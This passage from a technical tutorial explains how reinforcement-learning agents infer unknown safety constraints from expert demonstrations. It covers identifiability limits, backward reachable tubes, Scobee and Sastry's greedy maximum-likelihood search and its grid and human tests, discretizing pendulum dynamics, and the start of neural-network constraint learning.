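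Prior knowledge can let the learner infer that the middle of the pond is forbidden. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) assumes that the learner knows the constraint's general form and only needs its parameters. A state then counts as forbidden if every parameter setting that fits the data forbids it. If the learner assumes the pond is a rectangle, the band may be enough to determine its sides and therefore what lies inside them. But if the pond is a moat around a dry island, the learner will wrongly conclude that the island is forbidden too.

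### Limits that leave no trace

Experts avoid most places because they have no reason to go there. A driver who never enters a cul-de-sac may be obeying a sign or may just have no errand there. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three blocked regions, all consistent with the same path. Only one lies across the direct route, so only that one explains why the expert took a longer path. The other two might be real, but the path gives no evidence for them.

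Demonstrations can likewise fail to reveal a real constraint if the expert would behave the same way without it. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue and colleagues scored how closely the inferred constraints matched the true ones in four grids. In two grids, the score settled below a perfect match, even though the learned policies' rewards and costs approached the expert's. The missing constraints covered cells that would not have improved the expert's route. An agent can therefore match the expert's performance without learning every constraint, and the missing ones will matter if a new goal makes one of those cells worth entering.

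The same thing happens with soft constraints. Yue and colleagues prove that a soft constraint affects the expert's behaviour only if the expert uses the whole budget. With the loose planks, the budget of 0.1 led the expert to cross one time in ten. With a budget of 1, the expert would always cross, just as if there were no limit.

For continuous motion, the optimality conditions make this precise. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write the constraint as $c(x_t,u_t)\le 0$ for state $x_t$ and control $u_t$, with a multiplier $\lambda_t$ at each time step. An optimal trajectory satisfies

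$$\lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_t\,c(x_t,u_t)=0 .$$

The multiplier can be positive only where the trajectory touches the limit. If a robot cuts close around the corner of a box, the corner affects its path, so the path is evidence of the constraint. Where the robot has room to spare, the multiplier is zero and the constraint drops out of the equations.

Zhang and colleagues learn a model of how the system moves from the expert's data, use it to generate trajectories near the demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treat these as evidence of what is forbidden. The method needs an accurate model, because if a generated trajectory is physically impossible, the learner will mistake a physical limit of the system for a safety constraint.

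The constraint with the highest likelihood is still the one that forbids everything the expert didn't do. In the 5×5 grid, a learner that only maximized likelihood would forbid 18 cells after one demonstration, although only 7 or 8 are truly forbidden. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed amount from the objective for every forbidden state-action pair, so the learner doesn't forbid cells that the expert had little reason to enter. This keeps the constraint small, but the learner also misses any real prohibition on those cells.

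### A wrong reward that looks like a constraint

Suppose nothing is forbidden and the shortcut is steep, so each of its 4 steps takes 2.5 units of effort instead of 1. The shortcut takes 10 units in total and the long way takes 8, so the expert takes the long way. A learner that counts only steps will infer that A or B is forbidden.

The control interface can cause the same mistake. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent people whose demonstrations are inefficient because of the interface they use to control the robot. For example, if a joystick moves an arm along only one axis at a time, no demonstration will include diagonal movement, and a learner that doesn't model the joystick may infer that diagonal movement is forbidden. The designer can prevent this by including the joystick's limits in the nominal model when interpreting the demonstrations, then removing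 those limits when planning for the robot.

Most methods avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the learner knows the reward exactly, which Shah and colleagues call restrictive. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the opposite case, in which the learner knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. Its simplest example has one state and two actions. Action 2 earns 2 more than action 1, but the expert may choose it at most 75% of the time. The expert values some randomness as well as reward, and without the limit would choose action 2 about 88% of the time. The limit lowers this to 75%.

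An observer who doesn't know about the limit will infer that action 2 is worth only $\ln 3\approx1.10$ more than action 1, since that difference would produce the same 75% without a limit. An observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, because any larger difference would also push the expert up to the limit.

In this example, the inferred constraint also depends on the assumed reward. If the learner knows that the true reward difference is 2, it infers a limit with a multiplier of $2-1.10=0.90$. If it believes the difference is 1.10, it finds no evidence of a limit. If it believes the difference is 3, it infers a multiplier of 1.90, more than twice the true value.

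Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this to every finite constrained problem in which some policy keeps strictly within the limits. With the weight on randomness set to 1, the rewards that explain an expert policy $\pi_E$ are exactly

$$r(s,a)=\ln\pi_E(a|s)+\big(\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')]\big)+\sum_{i\in\text{active}} w_i\,c_i(s,a),\qquad w_i\ge 0 .$$

$\eta$ can be any function. The terms in brackets, known as potential shaping, change the timing of the reward but not which policy is best. The last sum runs over the constraints whose budgets the expert uses up. The learner can add any non-negative multiple of these constraints' costs to the reward, because the expert can't incur more cost to earn the extra reward.

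This ambiguity matters when the environment changes. It has been proved that a recovered reward works for every small change in the dynamics and every budget only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. One way to achieve that is to restrict the candidate rewards so that no two differ by shaping terms and constraint costs.

They tested this on a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas, giving the learner the expert's exact visiting frequencies. After learning a reward, they removed the restrictions and computed the best policy for that reward. When the learner accounted for the constraints and considered only rewards on the 20 boundary cells, which meets their condition, the policy was essentially perfect. When it considered rewards on all 36 cells, which doesn't meet the condition, the policy fell short by 0.0017 on the expert's objective. Ignoring the constraints during learning led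 to shortfalls of 0.29 and 0.59. Chassagne (2023) met a similar problem in a master's thesis, *Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning Challenges and Solutions for Real World Implementation*. One algorithm recovered a reward that made the expert's behaviour optimal but did not transfer to new dynamics.

### The feasible constraint set

If the demonstrations don't single out one constraint, the learner can try to describe all those that fit. Yue and colleagues call a cost function feasible if it makes the expert's policy optimal in the constrained problem. Their feasible constraint set contains the feasible cost functions that rule out as few state-action pairs as possible. For each pair, they compare the action's long-run cost with that of continuing to follow the expert:

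| Does the expert take the action? | Would it earn more reward than following the expert? | Its long-run cost must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | – | the same as the expert's |
| no | yes | higher than the expert's |
| no | no | no higher than the expert's |

Their informal explanation is stricter than the formal condition in one respect, because it treats an untaken route with the same reward as the expert's as a violation. The formal condition permits that route, which is more sensible, since an expert with two equally good routes may simply pick one.

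The definition uses the expert's policy in every state where one exists, including states the expert wouldn't normally visit, so it can settle the A-or-B question with only one task. Suppose each step earns −1, with no discounting, and someone places the expert in A. If the expert steps back and takes the long way, the total from A is −9, whereas going on through B would give −3. Moving into B therefore has a reward advantage of 6, and the constraint must forbid it. Entering A from the start has no advantage, because stepping back out again would give −10, compared with −8 for the long way, so the constraint falls only on B. If the expert placed in A had gone on through B instead, the constraint would have fallen on A. An expert who steps back might be avoiding both cells, but the set leaves A out because forbidding it isn't necessary.

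Yue and colleagues show that every cost function in the set has the form

$$c=\zeta A^r+(V^c-\gamma P V^c),$$

where $A^r$ is the reward advantage, $P$ describes how actions move the agent between states, and $V^c$ is the expert's expected future cost from each state. The scaling factor $\zeta$ is not determined by the behaviour. For a hard constraint, $V^c$ is zero, so the cost of moving from A into B is $6\zeta$, which can be any positive number.

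Soft constraints have a similar ambiguity, because multiplying the cost and the budget by the same positive number leaves the constraint unchanged. A cost of 1 per crossing with a budget of 0.1 is the same rule as a cost of 10 with a budget of 1. This is harmless as long as each cost is used with its original budget. If someone later sets the budget to 0.5, the agent is allowed to cross half the time under the first cost but only one time in twenty under the second. Treating the budget as known fixes the scale, but the learned costs are then meaningful only relative to that budget.

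Errors in the learner's model carry over to the constraint. Writing estimates with hats, Yue and colleagues prove that for every cost function in the true set there is one in the estimated set that satisfies

$$|c-\hat c|\;\le\;\gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)V^c\big|+\zeta\,\big|A^r-\hat A^r\big| .$$

A wrong model of the dynamics contributes to both terms, because the reward advantage also depends on where actions lead. A wrong estimate of the expert's policy contributes only to the advantage. The effects of both errors grow with the horizon. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the advantage multiplies dynamics errors by 18 and policy errors by about 17. A hard constraint removes only the first term.

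They propose two algorithms for collecting data that reduces these errors. In each state the agent visits, it observes an action drawn from the expert's policy as well as the next state. The learner counts these observations and calculates an upper bound on the cost error for each state-action pair. BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction) uses this bound as a temporary reward, so that the agent seeks out the pairs about which it is least certain. It collects a batch of data, updates the bounds, computes a new exploration policy, and stops once the error is below a target $\varepsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most of order

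$$\frac{\check\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\check\sigma$ grows with the horizon and as the smallest nonzero reward advantage shrinks. Halving the target error takes about four times as many samples.

BEAR spends some of its effort on states that no good policy would visit. PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration) explores only with policies that could still turn out to be optimal. They must earn nearly as much reward as the best policy found so far, and stay within a slightly relaxed budget under the estimated cost. Its sample bound is the smaller of BEAR's bound and

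$$\frac{\sigma^2(6\varepsilon_{K-1}+\alpha)^2SA}{\Delta_c^2\,\varepsilon_K^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the budget, $\varepsilon_{K-1}$ and $\varepsilon_K$ are the errors after the last two rounds, $\Delta_c$ is the smallest cost advantage, and $\sigma$ is much like $\check\sigma$. PCSE needs fewer samples when the budget is tight and when breaking the constraint costs much more than following the expert.

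Yue and colleagues compared the two algorithms with four standard exploration strategies on grids where 5% of moves were random. All six reached similar final performance, and PCSE needed the fewest samples. Neither algorithm can recover a constraint that leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, however many samples it collects. Both also need an expert who can respond in any state the agent reaches.

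### States where failure can no longer be avoided

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its braking rate, so it needs 25 metres to stop. At 10 m/s it would need 6.25 metres. The failure set contains only the states in which the car has hit the wall. The backward reachable tube also contains every state in which the car is moving too fast to stop in time, such as travelling at 20 m/s when it is 20 metres from the wall.

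A competent driver never enters the failure set or the tube. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove that forbidding either one leads to the same optimal policies. Any policy that enters the tube goes on to fail, so a policy that avoids failure must avoid the tube. The failure set is part of the tube, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids failure. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show whether the driver's rule is "don't hit the wall" or "don't get too close to the wall for your speed".

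They then show which of the two a common type of method returns. They assume an expert who values randomness enough to visit every state outside the tube at least occasionally. The learner starts with no constraint and visits every state, including those in the tube. A classifier compares the two, and its best possible output is

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

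where $\rho$ is how often each visits state $s$. The output is infinite where the learner goes and the expert never does, which is exactly the tube.

This is consistent with Chou and colleagues' result that a learner can prove only the outer band. Their result concerns what every explanation has in common, whereas this one describes the single answer the classifier gives. The classifier forbids every state the expert doesn't visit, which is correct here only because the assumed expert visits all the others. Using many tasks makes that assumption less demanding, since the demonstrations only have to cover the safe states collectively. A method that knows the dynamics and prefers the smallest constraint could return the wall alone.

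Qadri and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated car and a circular obstacle of radius 1. They used the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues, with about 200 demonstrations from different starts and goals, and calculated the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. One version of the car could reverse at speeds up to 0.9, faster than the simulated disturbances could push it, so its tube was almost the same as the obstacle. The other could reverse at only 0.1 and turned more slowly, so its tube was larger. In both cases, the learned constraint resembled the tube, with errors that Qadri and colleagues attribute to gaps in the demonstrations.

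The experiment covered only one type of vehicle and one obstacle, but the proof that demonstrations can't separate the tube from the failure set doesn't depend on it. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier work missed the difference because it often used agile systems, for which the two sets nearly coincide.

The difference matters when a designer transfers the constraint to another vehicle. Suppose a truck has to obey the car's constraint but brakes at half the car's rate. The constraint permits the truck to travel at 20 metres per second when it is 30 metres from the wall, but the truck needs 50 metres to stop from that speed. A planner that looks far enough ahead using the truck's own dynamics will brake in time, but a safety filter that checks only the current state won't.

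The truck's constraint is too cautious for a car. At 20 metres per second, the car must stay 50 metres from the wall, although 25 metres would be enough. The extra distance may make some tasks impossible.

Qadri and colleagues propose learning constraints from several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. For the car and the truck, that would leave the car's tube. The result gets closer to the failure set only if the data include a more agile system. They also suggest defining the constraint on features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the constraint can depend only on position, for example, a single demonstration of a car creeping up to the wall shows that every position in front of it is permitted.

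### Picking one constraint

An agent eventually has to act on one constraint. The table shows which one it would choose under different rules, given only the expert's original detour around A and B.

| Rule | Cells forbidden | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbid only what every explanation forbids | neither | the agent takes the shortcut and breaks the constraint |
| Choose the smallest constraint | A or B (a tie) | the agent uses a forbidden cell on another task |
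| Forbid everything the expert didn't visit | A, B and all other unvisited cells | the agent loses reward or has no permitted route |
| Use prior knowledge | whichever the designer thinks more likely | either kind of error, if the designer is wrong |

The first rule gives what Chou and colleagues call a conservative estimate, because it never forbids a safe cell. But it is the least cautious of the four rules for an agent to follow. Here it permits a route that the demonstrations prove is forbidden, because they don't prove which cell on the route is unsafe.

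Most methods prefer the smallest constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that this makes the demonstrations likely but may not recover the constraints the demonstrator followed. That may be enough for a single task, since forbidding either A or B keeps the agent off the shortcut. On another task, an agent that learned the wrong one could break the rule.

Lindner and colleagues take the cautious approach, permitting only behaviour whose average features are a mixture of those in the safe demonstrations. The neural network method of Zhang and colleagues also tends to be cautious. Part of its training objective pulls the edge of the learned constraint towards the expert's path. This works well if the expert stays close to the limit, but it forbids too much if the expert stays well within it.

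Designers can use prior knowledge to choose between candidate sets that fit the demonstrations equally well. Chou and colleagues let the designer score each set, for instance by giving better scores to sets in which neighbouring cells have the same label. This improved their reconstructions, but they could no longer guarantee that every cell marked as forbidden was actually forbidden.

How cautious the agent should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a route through A would save 4 steps on a new task, and the three explanations for the original detour are equally likely. A is forbidden in two of the three, so the expected harm from using it is two thirds of the harm of a violation. The agent should avoid A if a violation is worse than 6 extra steps, as a collision surely would be. Watching the expert do the new task would show whether A is permitted.

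## Finding forbidden states when the world is small and known

Scobee and Sastry's method is a good place to start because every step is exact. It needs a world small enough for a computer to list every state and action, and a learner that knows the reward and where each action leads. The learner can then calculate how likely the expert's behaviour is, and how much more likely it would be under each possible prohibition.

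### Removing probability

Suppose three routes lead to a goal. Route X has a reward of −2, Y has −4 and W has −5. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta=1$ and no constraints, an expert takes X with probability 0.84, Y with probability 0.11 and W with probability 0.04. Every demonstration uses Y.

Forbidding a route removes its probability, and the remaining routes share it in proportion to what they already had. Let $m(C)$ be the probability, under the nominal model, of all the trajectories that a constraint set $C$ forbids. Then $Z_C=(1-m(C))\,Z$, and the constraint changes the likelihood of $N$ demonstrations by a factor of

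$$\frac{P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)}{P(\mathcal{D}\mid \emptyset)}=\frac{1}{(1-m(C))^{N}},$$

as long as $C$ forbids none of the demonstrations. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without excluding anything the expert did. Forbidding X makes each demonstration 6.4 times as likely, whereas forbidding W makes it only 1.04 times as likely.

Scobee and Sastry consider three kinds of prohibition: a single state, a single action wherever the agent takes it, and a feature, such as "on grass", that many states or actions can share. They score all three with the same measure, $m$, so the learner can compare them directly. For example, it can test whether a ban on one cell, on left turns or on grass best explains a detour.

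If a prohibition leaves a state with no permitted action, Scobee and Sastry also forbid every action that leads to that state, and repeat the check until nothing changes. In the earlier example of the car and the wall, forbidding the wall also rules out every state in which the car is moving too fast to stop.

### Calculating the removed probability

Even a small grid has too many trajectories to list. With eight possible moves, there are more than a billion sequences of ten actions. Two passes through the model give the same answer as listing every trajectory would.

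The backward pass comes from Ziebart and colleagues. It starts at the final time step, where $z=1$, and works back to find $z_t(s)$, the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over every way of continuing from state $s$ at time $t$. With deterministic moves and no discounting,

$$z_t(s)=\sum_a e^{r(s,a)}\,z_{t+1}(s'),\qquad \pi(a|s,t)=\frac{e^{r(s,a)}\,z_{t+1}(s')}{z_t(s)},$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The resulting policy $\pi$ chooses one action at a time but gives every complete trajectory its maximum-entropy probability.

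The forward pass follows this policy from the start and records where the probability goes. Ziebart and colleagues' version counts the expected number of visits to each state, which is the wrong quantity here. If half of all trajectories visit a cell twice and the rest never do, the expected number of visits is 1, but forbidding the cell removes only half of the probability. Scobee and Sastry therefore track two numbers for each state: the probability $D_t(s)$ that the agent is there at time $t$, and the probability $F_t(s)$ that it is there and has already met the feature in question. They update the second number with

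$$F_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s,t)\Big[F_t(s)+\phi(s,a)\big(D_t(s)-F_t(s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is 1 if the state-action pair has the feature and 0 otherwise. The term $D_t(s)-F_t(s)$ covers only trajectories that have not met the feature before, so each trajectory counts once. Adding up $F$ over all states at the end gives $m$. States and actions count as features too, so a single run scores every candidate.

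### The greedy search

One prohibition is often not enough to explain the demonstrations. The grid in Scobee and Sastry's main experiment has 81 states, 8 actions and 2 coloured features, which makes 91 single prohibitions and more than $10^{27}$ combinations. Finding the best combination of a given size is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which involves choosing a fixed number of overlapping sets that together cover as much as possible. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly.

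Scobee and Sastry build up the constraint set greedily instead:

1. Calculate $m$ for every candidate under the current model.
2. Discard the candidates that would exclude a demonstration.
3. Take the remaining candidate with the largest $m$.
4. Stop if it improves the fit by no more than a chosen threshold.
5. Otherwise, forbid it, update the model and return to step 1.

A standard result on maximum coverage limits how much the shortcut can lose. Let $\hat C_i$ be the greedy set after $i$ rounds and $C_i^*$ the best possible set of $i$ prohibitions. Then

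$$m(\hat C_i)\;\ge\;\left[1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}\right] m(C_i^*).$$

The proof bounds the shortfall, which is how much less probability the greedy set removes than the best set. Adding all $i$ prohibitions in the best set would eliminate the shortfall, so adding at least one of them would eliminate at least $1/i$ of it. The greedy choice removes at least as much probability as that one would, so each round shrinks the shortfall to at most $(i-1)/i$ of its previous size. The guaranteed fraction is 1 for one prohibition, 0.75 for two and 0.70 for three, and it never falls below $1-1/e$, about 0.63.

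The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it applies to the probability removed, not to the likelihood of the demonstrations. If the best pair of prohibitions removes 99% of the probability, the greedy pair is guaranteed to remove at least 74%. The best pair would make each demonstration 100 times as likely, but the greedy pair might make it only 4 times as likely.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that every cell the algorithm forbids is truly forbidden. Suppose the expert's route has a nominal probability of 10% and six shortcuts have 15% each. Cells Q and R are forbidden, and each blocks a different three of the shortcuts. A third cell, P, is safe, but it lies on two of the shortcuts through Q and two of those through R. Forbidding P removes 60% of the probability, compared with 45% for Q or R, so the algorithm forbids P first. It then has to forbid both Q and R to block the last two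 shortcuts. P is now redundant, but the algorithm never removes it. A final check for prohibitions that no longer improve the fit would identify P as redundant.

### When to stop

Adding prohibitions never reduces the likelihood unless they exclude a demonstration, so the algorithm needs a reason to stop. Scobee and Sastry avoid using the likelihood itself, because its size depends on how many demonstrations there are. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

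$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathcal D}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_\tau P_{\mathcal D}(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathcal D}(\tau)}{P_C(\tau)} .$$

Here $P_{\mathcal D}(\tau)$ is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory $\tau$, and $P_C(\tau)$ is the model's probability of $\tau$ under the constraint set $C$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. In the three-route example, every demonstration uses Y, so the divergence is $-\ln P_C(Y)$.

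| Forbidden | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Probability of W | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.17 |
| X | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| X and W | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Forbidding X reduces the divergence by 1.86, and then forbidding W reduces it by another 0.31. The algorithm forbids both routes with a threshold of 0.1 but only X with a threshold of 0.5. The prohibition on W may well be false, since W is worse than Y and the expert has little reason to use it. If W had a reward of −8, forbidding it would reduce the divergence by only about 0.02, so the algorithm would not forbid it at either threshold.

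The reduction in divergence is $-\ln(1-m)$, where $m$ is the share of the current model's probability that the new prohibition removes. With a threshold of 0.1, the learner therefore accepts any prohibition that removes more than about 10% of the remaining probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the prohibition must remove more than about 39%. How much a prohibition removes depends on how rational the learner assumes the expert to be. With $\beta=3$ instead of 1, W would have a probability of only 0.05 once X was forbidden, so the learner would leave W permitted even at the lower threshold.

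The number of demonstrations does not appear in this formula. Forbidding W reduces the divergence by 0.31 whether the expert has taken Y once or a hundred times, although one trip is very weak evidence that W is forbidden. More demonstrations help because, if W is permitted, the expert will eventually use it, and the algorithm will then drop it from the candidates. An expert who is free to use W has a 73% chance of avoiding it on one trip, but only a 4% chance of avoiding it on all of ten trips.

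Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, give a formula that does take the number of demonstrations into account. Suppose there is at most one constraint left to find, and let $q$ be the probability, before seeing any demonstrations, that the leading candidate is real. After $N$ demonstrations that avoid it, Bayes' rule gives

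$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{avoided } N \text{ times})=\frac{q}{q+(1-m)^N(1-q)} .$$

(The published equation has a minus sign in the denominator where there should be a plus.) If $q$ is one half, the probability that W is forbidden is 58% after one demonstration and 96% after ten. Stocking and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable when several constraints are possible.

The algorithm can also stop too early. Suppose a fence blocks 20 equally good lanes, which together have 99% of the nominal probability, and the expert takes a detour that has the other 1%. Forbidding any one lane removes about 5% of the probability and reduces the divergence by 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm stops in the first round without forbidding anything, although the expert's behaviour is very unlikely under the nominal model. If the designer included a feature that all the blocked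 lanes share, the algorithm can forbid them in one step and reduce the divergence by 4.6.

For similar reasons, a threshold that works in one environment may not work in another. Shah and colleagues, who keep the greedy search in their extension to mixed experts, call setting the threshold arguably the most critical step. They tried four values from 0.01 to 2 on a 5×5 grid, and 2 gave the fewest false constraints. In the three-route example, even X would still be permitted with a threshold of 2.

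### Tests on a grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry's main experiment uses a 9×9 grid in which the agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It can move one cell in any direction, including diagonally, and its reward is minus the distance travelled. Some cells are green or blue. The true environment forbids certain cells, certain moves and one of the colours, and the learner must infer these constraints from 100 simulated demonstrations.

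With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm inferred a ban on one colour first, then on one move, then on four individual cells. All six bans were real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal is to the right and an expert would almost never make that move even without the ban.

They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten random sets of demonstrations for each setting. Lower thresholds increased the share of false constraints, and more demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the data closely but many of its constraints were false. When there are few demonstrations, a good fit is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are right. A threshold of 0.1 gave few false constraints once there were enough demonstrations, and still matched the data well.

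McPherson, Stocking and Sastry found a similar pattern in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), which extends the method to random outcomes. On their grid, the first few constraints made the demonstrations much more likely, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth constraint was still real, but the sixth was false and lay right at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. No stopping point based on the size of the gain can perfectly separate real constraints from false ones.

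These grids are favourable tests because the simulated experts match the learner's assumptions exactly. Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and recorded which cells each person crossed between a fixed start and goal. They inferred the nominal reward by applying maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to walks across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm could forbid only cells, and the threshold was again 0.1.

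The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It forbade only some of the obstacle's cells, but forbidding those made visits to the rest unlikely. It also forbade three cells outside the obstacle. Finding the rest of the obstacle would have required a lower threshold, which could have added more false constraints.

*Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee's dissertation (2020), examines the three false constraints more closely. The model predicted the volunteers' paths better with the inferred constraints, including the false ones, than with the true outline of the obstacle. The inferred constraints shifted more of the predicted paths to the left of the obstacle, which was closer to how people walked. Scobee suggests that something missing from the model was influencing the volunteers. If so, the false constraints were compensating for an incomplete reward,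 and more walks by the same people might not have removed the error.

### Where the method breaks down

As in the bridge example, a single violation rules out the true constraint. Suppose 99 demonstrations use Y and one uses the forbidden route X. The algorithm can no longer forbid X, and forbidding W would reduce the divergence by only 0.04. With a threshold of 0.1, it forbids nothing, even though the model predicts that 84% of trips will use X and only 1% do. Someone must remove every violating demonstration beforehand, which is difficult if nobody knows the constraint. Scobee suggests borrowing from research on learning task specifications, where methods can tolerate some demonstrations that accidentally break the specification.

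The method also requires known, deterministic dynamics. Scobee and Sastry expect its formula for trajectory probabilities to still be a reasonable approximation if randomness has little effect on the expert's behaviour.

Finally, the two passes need a finite list of states. Robots and people move through continuous space, so a designer must approximate their motion with a grid to use the method.

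### From continuous motion to a grid

Stocking and colleagues show how to do this for systems with known equations of motion. Their main example is a pendulum, whose state is its angle and angular velocity. They divide the range of each into intervals, treat each pair of intervals as a cell, and use a few evenly spaced torques as the actions.

An ordinary grid world lets the agent move to any neighbouring cell, but a pendulum swinging quickly to the left can't suddenly move right. One method finds where an action leads by starting a simulation at the centre of a cell, applying a constant torque for a fixed time $\Delta t$, and checking which cell the pendulum ends up in. It also records every candidate constraint region the pendulum passes through on the way. Otherwise, the agent could cross a forbidden region between time steps undetected.

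The learner only needs to know which candidate regions each demonstration enters, so that it can rule those regions out as constraints. The demonstrations don't have to be converted into sequences of grid moves. Stocking and colleagues recommend candidates of equal size, because a larger region usually removes more probability and so has an advantage whether or not it is really forbidden.

The method was tested on 100 candidate regions, one of them forbidden. Simulated experts had five seconds to reach a target state with as little torque as possible. There were 65 usable demonstrations for each of two choices of forbidden region. With a suitable $\Delta t$, the method ranked the true region among the five most likely after nine demonstrations on every grid tested, from 100 to 1,600 cells.

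$\Delta t$ mattered most on the coarsest grid. With 100 cells and a $\Delta t$ of 0.2 seconds, the simulated pendulum often failed to leave its cell, and the method performed poorly. For example, a pendulum in one of the slowest cells moves about 0.12 radians in that time, but has to move 0.31 to reach the next angle. Using 400 cells made the results much less sensitive to $\Delta t$. Finer grids reproduced the motion more accurately but hardly improved the constraint inference, which depends only on how often trajectories enter each candidate region.

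Stocking and colleagues also tried a variable-length pendulum, a simplified model of a person standing up from a chair. They hope this kind of analysis could eventually reveal which movements people with lower back pain avoid, but they did not test it on patients. The model has four state variables, and they used a grid of 2,500 cells. After five simulated demonstrations, the two most likely regions closely matched the true constraint. The calculation took about five minutes on one processor core, and most of it can be done before recording any demonstrations.

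The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten intervals per variable, a pendulum needs 100 cells, while a robot arm with six joints, each with an angle and a velocity, needs a trillion. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grid by sampling. The method uses deep reinforcement learning to train a policy that approximates the unconstrained maximum-entropy expert, then simulates that policy many times. The share of simulated trajectories that enter a candidate region estimates $m$. With 10,000 independent samples, the chance that this share differs by more than 0.02 from the policy's true probability of entering the region is below 0.1%, but the policy may be a poor approximation of the expert.

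On the pendulum, sampling was about as accurate as the grid when the forbidden region was near a stable position, and more accurate when the region was in an unstable part of the motion, where small errors in the grid matter more. Sampling was also tested on a model car that a person steered by remote control around an obstacle on a track. The track was divided into 28 candidate regions, and the algorithm inferred the forbidden one separately from each of seven drives. It picked the region that best matched the obstacle on three drives. On the other four it picked the region next to it, because the person had turned earlier than necessary.

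Sampling still requires known dynamics, a known reward and a predefined list of candidate regions. If no candidate resembles a forbidden region, the method will miss that region or substitute the nearest match, however accurate the samples are.

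## Learning a constraint with a neural network

The greedy search and its sampling version can only choose from a list of candidate prohibitions. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network that rates every state and action, including ones that appear in no demonstration. Their method requires a simulator for training, but not its underlying equations.

### Ratings instead of a list

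This network is the feasibility function mentioned earlier, written $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Its ratings run from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). (Later methods learn a probability distribution over this rating, which also shows how uncertain it is.) A trajectory's rating is the product of the ratings of its steps, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)=\prod_t\zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t)$. This product takes the place of the yes-or-no indicator in the maximum-entropy likelihood, so the average log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations becomes

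$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\beta r(\tau_i)+\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\big]-\log\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

To improve the network, the learner needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. The rewards of the demonstrations don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out. For the integral, which plays the role of $Z$, the identity $\nabla\zeta=\zeta\,\nabla\log\zeta$ gives

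$$\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta=\int\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\zeta_\theta(\tau)}{Z_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The fraction is the probability of $\tau$ for a maximum-entropy agent that obeys the current constraint. The integral is therefore an average over that agent's trajectories, and

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)}_{\text{expert}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]}_{\text{current policy}} .$$

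The expert term raises the ratings of what the expert did, while the policy term lowers the ratings of what the current policy does. The two terms cancel where the expert and the policy behave alike.

In the lion example, suppose the network rates the upper bridge 1 and the lower bridge 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the model still gives the lower bridge a probability of 0.79. The expert never uses that bridge, so the policy term lowers its rating. The probability falls to 0.42 at a rating of 0.1 and to 0.07 at a rating of 0.01. This effect weakens as the model's behaviour approaches the expert's.

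Papadopoulos and Vouros object that the product of the step ratings is too strict, because one low rating can make a whole trajectory look infeasible. Ratings only slightly below 1 can do the same in a long trajectory. A trajectory of 1,000 steps, each rated 0.99, has a rating of about 0.00004.

### The training loop

The policy is a second neural network. Anwar and colleagues alternate between the two:

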